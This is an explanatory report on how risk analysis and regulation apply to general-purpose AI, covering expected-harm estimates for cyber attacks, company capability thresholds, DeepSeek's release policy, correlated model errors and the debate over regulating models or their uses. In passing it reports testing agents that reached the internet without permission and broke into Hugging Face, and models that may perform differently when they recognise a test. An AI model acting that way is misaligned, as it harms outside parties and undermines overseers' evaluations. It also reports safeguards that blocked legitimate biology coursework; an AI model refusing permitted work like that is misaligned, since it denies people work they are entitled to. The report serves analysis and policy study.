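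Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. As a result, the Commission can already enforce the rules lawmakers added last, while most of the original plan has yet to take effect. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants does not have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and training data until December 2027.

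Other laws protect people in the meantime. The Dutch fine on Clearview AI, for example, rested on data protection law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also makes it easier for companies to process personal data to detect bias. This could help with tests like the one of the British police software, where testers needed to know each volunteer's ethnic group.

Enforcing the rules on models will require people who can test those models. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (16 November 2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

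## How risk analysis changes when a system has no fixed purpose

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants will have to make it accurate enough for that purpose. The developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models must instead look for ways the model could contribute to serious, large-scale harm, whatever customers buy it for. These duties call for different kinds of risk analysis. When a system has a fixed purpose, the analyst can start from that use and count how often something goes wrong. When it doesn't, the analyst usually starts from an outcome people fear, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, and asks how much the model would help a particular person bring it about.

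### Two procedures side by side

The table compares the analysis of a police face search with the analysis of a general-purpose model that can attack computers.

| Step | Police face search | Cyber attack ability of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hazard | Follow a search from photograph to arrest and note what could go wrong | Choose a feared outcome and work back through the steps an attacker must complete |
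| Who is exposed | Mainly people whose photographs are in the database | Anyone who depends on a computer that an attacker might choose |
| Likelihood | Wrong matches as a share of searches | Number of attempts, and the chance that each succeeds |
| Severity | Loss of privacy, a police visit, an arrest | Anything from a stolen password to a power cut |
| What testers can test | The whole matching task, with known right answers | Some of the attacker's steps, on simulated or already repaired software |
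| Who can intervene | The officer, the police force and the supplier | The developer, while it hosts the model, and the people defending the target |
| What people learn after release | Police can trace a wrongful arrest to a particular search | Developers see misuse of their own service, but not of downloaded copies |

Where an analyst starts affects which hazards they are likely to find. An analyst who traces a face search through to the arrest will find the risk that an officer treats a match as proof, because officers are part of the process. A coding assistant has no single process to trace, so the analyst has to think of a harm first, such as a break-in at a water company, and then ask whether the assistant could help with it. This method misses any outcome nobody has thought of, which is presumably why the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to look beyond its four named risks.

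Likelihood is also harder to establish. A false-match rate is a share of a known number of searches, but to estimate the likelihood of cyber attacks, an analyst needs to know how many people will attempt one with the model's help, which testing the model cannot show.

Some of the earlier cases fit neither column well. Software that answers customers' emails can leave applicants without a job even when it makes no mistakes, so economists had to look for the harm in employment records. No human attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. To analyse that kind of risk, one could count the tasks people give to agents, instead of criminals' attempts, and estimate how often an agent attacks something outside its task.

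### What the model adds for a particular person

An analyst who starts from a feared outcome has to separate what the model contributes from what a user could have done anyway. CSIS describes the user as climbing a ladder towards the outcome. Some rungs, such as money, training or equipment, are already there, and a model can add others. A model that explains uranium enrichment barely helps an ordinary person get closer to a nuclear weapon, because they have no uranium or centrifuges. A government with a civilian nuclear industry already has trained staff and factories, so the same explanation could fill one of its few remaining gaps.

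A model's marginal risk therefore depends on the kind of user. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the outcome, the person and what that person already has, then identify which obstacles the model weakens and which remain.

Analysts also have to choose what to compare each model with. Suppose people complete some dangerous task 10 times in 100 with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models raises that number by four. With the fifth model, people succeed 30 times in 100, three times as often as in 2021. A company that compared each model only with the one before could approve all five as minor changes.

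OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, as Anterola and colleagues note in their July 2026 comparison of company policies. The previous model is still a useful baseline when a company decides on a single release. If anyone can already download the fourth model, withholding the fifth prevents only the last 4 points.

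### A formula for expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to put such comparisons into numbers. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world with the model and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm the model adds, which they sum over all kinds of attack.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies. Two per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. Then a new model attracts more criminals and makes them more skilled, so that they make 1,500 attempts a year and 6 per cent succeed. The expected harm is now 1,500 × 0.06 × $1 million, or $90 million a year, of which the model has added $70 million.

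The analyst can divide the $70 million by cause:

- If only the number of attempts had risen, 500 extra attempts at the old success rate would have produced 10 more break-ins, costing $10 million.
- If only the success rate had risen, the original 1,000 attempts would have produced 40 more break-ins, costing $40 million.
- The remaining $20 million comes from both changes together, because the 500 extra attempts also benefit from the higher success rate.

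This division helps to compare possible responses. Keeping new criminals away from the model while existing ones still used it would save $30 million. Better defences that brought the success rate back to 2 per cent would save $60 million, even if all 1,500 attempts went ahead.

The developer could also restrict who can use the model. If that cut the added harm from $70 million to $7 million, total harm would be $27 million, because the developer can't prevent the $20 million that criminals would cause without its model.

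Expected harm is an average, so very different situations can have the same value. An extra $70 million a year could mean 70 ordinary break-ins, or a one in ten chance of a single attack that costs $700 million. This matters for laws that refer to single events, such as California's law on frontier AI, which covers incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point for their yearly totals, but they acknowledge that a yearly total above $1 billion doesn't mean any one incident would reach it.

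### Which inputs anyone has measured

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, assuming any member of the public could send it requests. They calculate that such a model would add $67.9 billion a year to the worldwide cost of cybercrime. Outside evidence supports two of the inputs.

One figure is the current cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year. Other researchers estimated it from surveys of victims and security spending, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other figure is the model's success rate of six in ten on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

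The researchers acknowledge that they chose the remaining inputs themselves. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, adjusting the number of attempts, success rates and costs until the figures matched that total. They also assumed how many extra attempts the model would lead to, such as 20 per cent more for credential phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords.

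The measured success rate enters the calculation for only two of the ten kinds of attack, which together contribute $18 billion to the total. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total, mostly through phishing, fraud and other common crimes.

Even for those two kinds of attack, a success rate of 60 per cent may be far too high, because the simulated network had no defenders. When the researchers instead multiplied estimates for each step of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent. They report this sevenfold difference as an open problem.

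The calculation also applies the new success rate only to the extra attempts. It therefore omits the added harm from existing criminals who succeed more often by using the model, which the formula is supposed to include. In the invented example, it would give 500 × 0.06 × $1 million, or $30 million, instead of $70 million.

The omission could be large. For ransomware and similar attacks on big companies, the researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 50 per cent and a cost of $4 million per success. They assume the model would lead to 5,000 more attempts with a success rate of 60 per cent, adding $12 billion in harm. If the original 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the added harm would total $32 billion.

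The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders, which raises the total. CSIS notes that after the July breach, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the most common crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

Because of these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues draw only one strong claim from the figures, that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion a year. Their calculation gives $13.6 billion even with the lowest estimate of the current cost of cybercrime. The assumed numbers of extra attempts would have to be almost 14 times too high for that figure to drop below $1 billion. An error that large is possible, since nobody has measured those numbers.

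### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but decline to put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that we can't estimate the number of attempts from past records. Nobody has observed how often a whole attack of this kind succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

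If an analyst overestimates the success rate of ransomware, next year's crime figures may reveal the mistake. Analysts have no such record for checking estimates of biological attacks, so they rely on expert opinion, which structured interviews can make more careful but cannot verify.

Tests of models don't fill the gap. The researchers looked for a test that covers a whole attack, has been validated by other organisations and isn't already too easy for current models, but found none. Trials with novices, for instance, cover the laboratory work but not the steps before or after it.

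Analysts also disagree about how to combine the stages of an attack. If an attacker must pass every stage, one very difficult stage keeps the overall chance of success low. But some stages may have alternative routes. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the attacker's chance of getting through is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so an analyst who considered only one route would overestimate the protection. Anterola and colleagues think two of their six stages probably have such alternatives, but say that experts disagree.

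The researchers instead describe the evidence that a numerical threshold would need. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply only if the model helped at the stages that currently stop attackers, because making an easy stage easier changes little. Until someone does this work, the lack of a figure is not evidence that the risk is small.

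### How companies word their thresholds

Companies can't wait for a reliable estimate of harm before they decide how to protect a model. Most therefore use capability thresholds, which they can check before release. The policies that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026 differ in how closely they tie a threshold to harm.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cyber attacks if it has certain capabilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model that can automate attacks could therefore reach OpenAI's level but not Google DeepMind's, if good defences were likely to keep the extra damage small. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder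 to test, because the company has to make the same kinds of assumptions about attackers that the expected-harm formula requires.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have roughly similar lower thresholds for biological weapons, all concerning models that help people with limited training or resources. The upper thresholds are harder to compare, and Google DeepMind had not published one.

The companies also have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. Because faster research could make many different risks worse, these thresholds are based on the speed of progress rather than on a particular attack. Anthropic's requires AI progress at twice the expected rate for a year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. OpenAI's requires five times the 2024 rate for "several months".

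If "several" means three, both cases add 12 months of progress. A year at double speed produces two years' worth, and three months at five times the speed produce 15 months' worth.

Anterola and colleagues propose the faster version, five times the normal rate for at least three months, as a minimum that all three companies could accept. They tested it on Mythos Preview with Anthropic's index of model ability. Mythos Preview scored 161, about four and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate of improvement, well short of five. It exceeds Anthropic's factor of two, but over a much shorter period than a year, and the gain was only about seven months.

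### Why a test gives only a lower bound on ability

A model that breaks into a simulated network is able to do so, but a model that fails may be able to as well, because the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or bad instructions. A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, and how close it comes to the true level depends on how well the testers elicit that ability.

Anterola and colleagues cite research in which models tested on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network performed up to 59 per cent better when given 100 million tokens to work with instead of 10 million. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off. A company whose policy doesn't specify how many tokens to use in testing could therefore stay below its own threshold simply by testing with fewer tokens.

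The researchers' proposed threshold for cyber attacks fixes both the token budget, at 100 million, and the software that connects the model to its tools. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack often enough that the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. This is meant to keep a single lucky run from triggering the threshold.

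That requirement doesn't achieve its aim, because a single lucky run would still trigger the threshold. One completed attack proves that the rate is above zero, and the lower end of the interval the researchers use is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25 per cent. To prevent this, the researchers could require the lower end to exceed 5 per cent, which would take three successes in ten.

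Failure is even harder to interpret, because ten runs leave a wide margin of error. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform differently. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor in a trial measuring help with biology.

A test can establish the minimum a model can do without establishing the minimum harm it would cause, because a model that succeeds on an undefended network might fail against a real company's defenses. The same test can therefore lead testers to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate the damage it would cause.

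Testers of face recognition software have less of this problem. They can run the product police use, at the setting police use, and nobody expects a better-worded request to produce more matches.

### Release conditions and DeepSeek's policy

Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for open public access and about 0.5 for public access with safety filters. It is 2 for downloadable weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into their own tools. In the invented example, publishing the weights would raise the added harm from $70 million to $140 million.

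If the developer sells only to customers it has checked, the multiplier varies with the attacker, from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who will rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for governments, which can set up a company that looks like a legitimate customer.

The researchers chose all these multipliers themselves, without measurements. They calculate that a developer would have to cut the harm to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring it below $1 billion a year. To check whether a real company achieves that, auditors would need to know how often impostors pass its identity checks, how often users get round its filters and how well it protects the weights from theft.

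The multiplier is close to zero for a model that stays inside the company. That value accounts for theft and employee misuse, but not for agents that attack outsiders without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became popular by letting anyone download its models, set conditions for doing so in future. The policy covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, which are almost the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice covers. DeepSeek will assess each model separately in each area, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be dangerous in one of them.

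According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek will sort models into three levels by comparing them with competing models:

- L1 models are weaker than the best downloadable models in the relevant area. DeepSeek can publish their weights after standard checks.
- L2 models match or beat the best downloadable models but are weaker than the best closed ones. They need a further threat assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release them in stages.
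- L3 models match or beat the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. If it can't, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will decide separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer the model through its own website and online service, so a model could be approved for online use but not for download. DeepSeek also plans to test models it is considering for download without the online service's protections, because a downloaded copy may not include them. This should give a better idea of what people could do with the weights, but they could also train the model further, so a thorough test would have to try that too.

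DeepSeek's levels measure marginal risk, with competing models as the baseline. This makes sense because withholding a model protects few people if anyone can download an equally capable one elsewhere. But if another company publishes a stronger model, an unchanged DeepSeek model could move from L2 to L1 and face fewer checks. If several companies followed the same rule, small increases in risk could add up, as they did across the five models.

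The policy had not yet stopped any release when Exame reported on it. DeepSeek itself will judge what counts as "a sufficient margin", so the policy's effect will depend on how strictly the company interprets that phrase.

### When one model is behind many products

Generality also changes the harms of products that do have a fixed purpose. One company might sell a program that screens job applicants, another might sell one that assesses loan applications, and both programs might run on the same general-purpose model. If the model misreads a certain kind of work history, both programs may reject the same person.

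Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one program to check another. Suppose a pharmacy uses one program to read prescriptions and a second to check the first, and each misreads 5 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same prescription about 25 times in 10,000. If they run on the same model, and the second misreads half of the prescriptions that the first misreads, both will be wrong 250 times in 10,000. Each program's error rate is still 5 per cent, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

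Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

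Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would affect people too. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but the more accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who chooses two highly accurate models from different suppliers may therefore get less independence than expected.

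Kim and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, but later research has found similar patterns in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models could correct their mistakes. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. In the test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

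The expected-harm formula doesn't account for the added harm when many systems fail at once. Suppose 100 clinics rely on software that fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one clinic is affected on a typical day, and its patients can go to another. If all the clinics use the same model, all 100 may fail on the same day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but patients are worse off when they have nowhere else to go. To include this in the analysis, an analyst would have to make the harm from each failure depend on how many others happen at the same time.

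Kim and colleagues examined a similar problem in hiring. They had 20 models rate real CVs against real job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers used a random mix of models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). If they had all used the same model for the same job description, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 per cent would have got no interviews.

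Random choice is a generous standard, because good recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Shared models also had some advantages. In a second simulation, 30 employers each hired one of 60 applicants. When every employer used the same model, the people hired got jobs they liked better, because the same applicants received many offers and could choose among them. Employers did best with the latest models, because the models' accuracy mattered more than their similarity.

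Shared models may therefore affect who gets hired more than how many people get hired. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring software for bias, but an audit of one employer's software can't show whether other employers are rejecting the same people. To find that out, an auditor would have to run the same applications through many employers' software and count the applicants rejected by all of them.

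## Whether risk lies in the model or in its use

If a flaw in one general-purpose model leads 20 employers to reject the same applicant, a regulator could act against the employers, who chose to use the model for hiring, or against the developer, who built it. The first option treats the risk as a matter of use and the second as a property of the model. Researchers disagree about which is right, and the answer affects whom a law should bind and which tests are useful.

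### An email is malicious only in context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that risk should be judged by how a model is used. Their main example is a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text could come from any colleague, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model is not given. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

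Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about general laboratory work, and to disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output, as with email scanners that block dangerous links. Developers can still look for misuse by reviewing whole accounts, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a person's aims than one does.

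The argument has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nudity, which inconveniences far fewer users than blocking all email would.

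Events in 2026 support much of this. Anthropic's biology classifiers could not reliably separate legitimate research from weapons work, so the company began vetting scientists. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) had proposed a similar solution because the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written under a pseudonym, claims that Fable 5's safeguards at launch blocked even undergraduate coursework. This is one critic's account, but false alarms are to be expected from a filter that lacks context.

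Other parts of the essay have held up less well. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly available models added little to the cybersecurity risk from automated discovery of software flaws. Two years later, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. It was not an open model, but the lag between closed and open models had shrunk to months, so the 2024 finding is no longer reliable.

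The essay also predicted that developers would avoid finding out how well their models could hack, because a developer who knew would have to admit to releasing a dangerous product. Anthropic did find out, and it withheld the model from the public, an option the essay had overlooked. But the incentive remains, since a company can still stay below its own threshold by testing less thoroughly.

### Rules for hiring software and rules for storybooks

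Most task-specific systems that worry regulators help make decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. These systems all raise questions about bias, privacy and the right to an explanation, so one law can cover many of them. A general-purpose model can do the same jobs, but it can also write a children's story, which may be unsuitable for the child's age, or draft a contract, which may cite a case that doesn't exist.

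In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which regulators can learn little from about any particular harm. They call rules based on such features "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

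Some lawmakers have confused AI that generates content with AI that scores people. A New Mexico bill covers generative AI but would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind each output. Nobody could list those factors for a chatbot's poem the way a lender could for a credit score.

Rules about a technique also encourage companies to switch techniques. Wang and colleagues cite EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. The EU's approach to AI models has a comparable gap. The Commission's guidelines leave out the protein model ESM3 because it doesn't generate language.

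Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model well enough to base a law on the results. Testers can measure a task-specific system against its task in a limited range of situations, and other testers can repeat the work. Tests of general-purpose models often measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which may predict little about performance in a particular job. The results can also change when a customer words the instructions differently or trains the model further.

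This criticism is less convincing for tests of a specific dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network has a clear target, and the institute can put any model through the same steps. A regulator could use the results to decide which models need closer scrutiny, but not to predict how many real companies an attacker would break into, because the simulated network has no defenders.

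Regulating use is also difficult in the case of computer intrusion. Intrusion is already a crime whatever tool the attacker uses, but the police may never identify the attacker. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face had no human attacker, and OpenAI was using the models only to test them. Lawmakers could require a licence for such testing, as they do for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. But they would need to know what the models can do before they could decide which tests need a licence.

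### Three problems that begin with the model

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue that regulators should act before anyone puts a dangerous model to use. They are concerned with highly capable general models that could severely threaten public safety, and they give three reasons why such models need rules of their own:

- Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them.
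- Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably prevent people from misusing it.
- The abilities can spread quickly to people who will ignore any safeguards.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and an authority that could enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers would assess each model before release and bring in outside experts. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a small competitor could. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't make the problems the paper describes less real.

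In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have abilities this dangerous. Three years later, Mythos Preview gained hacking skill along with its general coding skill, but Anthropic noticed this before release. OpenAI's staff also saw agents reaching the internet without permission more than six weeks before the breach. Both companies detected the problem in time but responded differently. Testing a model therefore helps only if the developer is prepared to stop when the results are bad.

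The evidence on misuse and spread is clearer. The UK AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it examined, and GPT-5.5 soon completed the same simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed.

Rapid spread supports both sides, however. It means that regulators have to act while a few companies still control the ability. It also means that restrictions on those companies will only work for a while, and that most of the protection will eventually have to come from defences outside the model, such as repaired software.

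Cullen O'Keefe takes this middle position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe, who was also one of Anderljung's co-authors, argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind in general. Removing dangerous biology from the training data, for example, changes the model itself and doesn't depend on guessing a user's intentions. Other safeguards, such as updating a hospital's outdated software, have to be put in place outside the model.

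Wang and colleagues would allow rules about models as a last resort, where rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They compare catastrophic AI risks to nuclear accidents, for which punishment after the fact is not enough. Anderljung and colleagues call their proposal one part of a wider policy and say that harms from current systems need urgent attention.

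The remaining disagreement is mostly about which risks qualify as severe and plausible. There is now a good case that cyber attacks qualify, since models have found serious flaws in real software and broken into a real company. The case is less settled for biology, where the only randomised laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices.

For biological attacks, Wang and colleagues want regulators to ask which obstacles AI weakens. For example, AI might let an attacker skip a step or replace a controlled ingredient with one that anyone can buy. Where a physical obstacle remains, governments can strengthen it by screening orders for biological materials or licensing laboratories. These measures work regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker used.

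### What 200 incidents show

Evidence from past harms tends to favour looking at how AI is used. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined reports from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that had collected more than 1,200 cases since November 2020. From an earlier study of over 200 incidents, she identified six ways in which AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

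| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer intends the harm | "Nudify" apps |
| Misuse | A user causes harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful messages in celebrities' cloned voices |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased results | A program in Arkansas that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
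| Failure of human oversight | People don't notice or overrule a bad result | Staff who confirmed false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | The system works, but does damage in its setting | A Starbucks scheduling tool that left staff with unpredictable hours |

The cheating case involved an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass. Voice recognition software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious, which should have raised doubts about the software. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled people's visas. As with the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a human check failed to stop the error.

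Integration harm can occur even when the system makes no errors. Chicago's police installed microphones to detect gunfire, and officers responded to the alerts about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach people who called 911.

AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had misused a model or built one to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model a system runs on.

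Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities, citing the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems. This is a good argument against regulating only the most powerful models, since such rules would not have helped the test-takers in Britain. But Hoffmann doesn't calculate a correlation, and the database doesn't contain the information needed to calculate one.

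Suppose, for example, that 10,000 simple systems cause 90 incidents and 100 highly capable ones cause 10. The simple systems cause 90 per cent of the incidents, yet each capable system is about 11 times as likely to cause one. Readers could not find this difference from the database, because it records incidents but not how many systems of each kind are in use.

The database also depends on journalists. Hoffmann warns that it contains too many striking cases and probably too few mundane ones, such as integration harm. It mostly omits harms with no single incident, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, or employers never advertising entry-level jobs. Still, repeated reports of the same failure, such as wrongful arrests after face searches, are enough to show that it is real and how it happens.

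The record is nearly useless for measuring the risk of rare disasters. The database was almost five years old when Hoffmann's report appeared. If a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without one. Five quiet years would therefore be unsurprising whether the risk were negligible or alarmingly high. The models have also changed so much in that time that the early years provide little evidence about current ones.

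Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence, and the database accepts them. However, under Hoffmann's categories, the Hugging Face breach would probably count as an AI failure, as false face matches do, because neither the developer nor a user intended it. An analyst looking for signs of a larger disaster would need to know which model was involved and what access it had. Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting of detailed information about the AI system.

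### When "it has many uses" is an excuse

People don't usually hold a telephone maker responsible for a robbery planned by phone. Companies that provide general-purpose models sometimes ask to be treated the same way when people misuse their models. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this puzzling, because it isn't obvious why a technology's good uses should excuse its provider from responsibility for the bad ones. They argue that a technology's generality is a persuasive defense in some circumstances but not in others. Several of these circumstances come up in older disputes.

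Whether responsibility falls on the provider or the user depends partly on what the provider was trying to do. In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided that Sony was not liable when people used its video recorders to copy television programmes illegally, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it decided that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable because it had encouraged its customers to infringe copyright. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how courts could apply both rules to generative AI. Users would be responsible for what they make, as they are with Photoshop, but a provider that had tuned a model to infringe copyright would lose its protection. By the same reasoning, the seller of a "nudify" app could not defend itself by arguing that its product is general-purpose, but the developer of the underlying image model might be able to.

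The developer's control over how a model is used also matters. A company that hosts a model can monitor requests and close accounts, whereas a telephone maker doesn't know what its customers are saying. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should bear some responsibility, partly because they keep this kind of control. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't stop a particular user from using them, but it did choose to publish them.

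There are good reasons not to make developers pay for all misuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that intelligence has far more uses than a railway, and compares such a rule to charging developers for "the negative externalities of civilization itself". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), argues that only big businesses with large legal teams could then afford to build general tools. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Reverse Spiderman Principle* warns that a company gains power over its customers when it has to answer for them. A developer liable for every misuse would have to watch its users closely and refuse any doubtful request.

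These objections concern harm that customers cause. They are much weaker when the developer itself has been careless, which is usually a question of negligence. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), negligence may be hard to prove against an agent's developer because agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. A developer might also defend itself by showing that it followed accepted professional practice, provided that practice is logically defensible.

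That defence should become harder to use as incidents accumulate. After July 2026, a company that tests hacking agents on an insecure network can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen an escape. OpenAI also could not have blamed a customer for the breach, because it was both the developer and the operator. Criminal law traditionally holds a technology's operator responsible, according to Just Security. A model's generality therefore excuses very little when the developer is also the user, even if it might excuse more when they are separate parties.

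*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing legal principles can deal with new technologies better than special laws can. Existing principles could probably handle a claim by Hugging Face, which knows who broke in and what it had to repair. They would be little help to a graduate who can't tell which employer, if any, would have hired her without AI, and they can't adequately compensate anyone for a disaster that kills thousands.

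### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to how much attention catastrophic risks receive, whether or not the arguments about those risks are sound. After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, AlgoSoc (2023) published an opinion piece arguing that policy had "taken a wrong turn" by concentrating on the most advanced models. In NYU Tandon's *AI snake oil is here, and it’s a distraction*, the engineer Siddharth Garg calls for more discussion of foreseeable short-term harms. The AI Now Institute (2025) argues that talk of "speculative" existential risks and of an arms race has distorted decisions about how much risk to accept from military AI.

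Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. If worry about catastrophe displaced other worries, people who read the headlines about catastrophic risks should have been less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation.

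Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public less concerned about problems such as biased software, though it can't show what years of such coverage would do.

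The critics, however, are mainly worried about what governments and funders do. A survey respondent can give both kinds of risk the highest rating, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings can't spend eight on bias and eight on biological weapons, and grant money spent on one research project can't also pay for another. Public concern about both could therefore stay the same while money and legislative time shift from one to the other.

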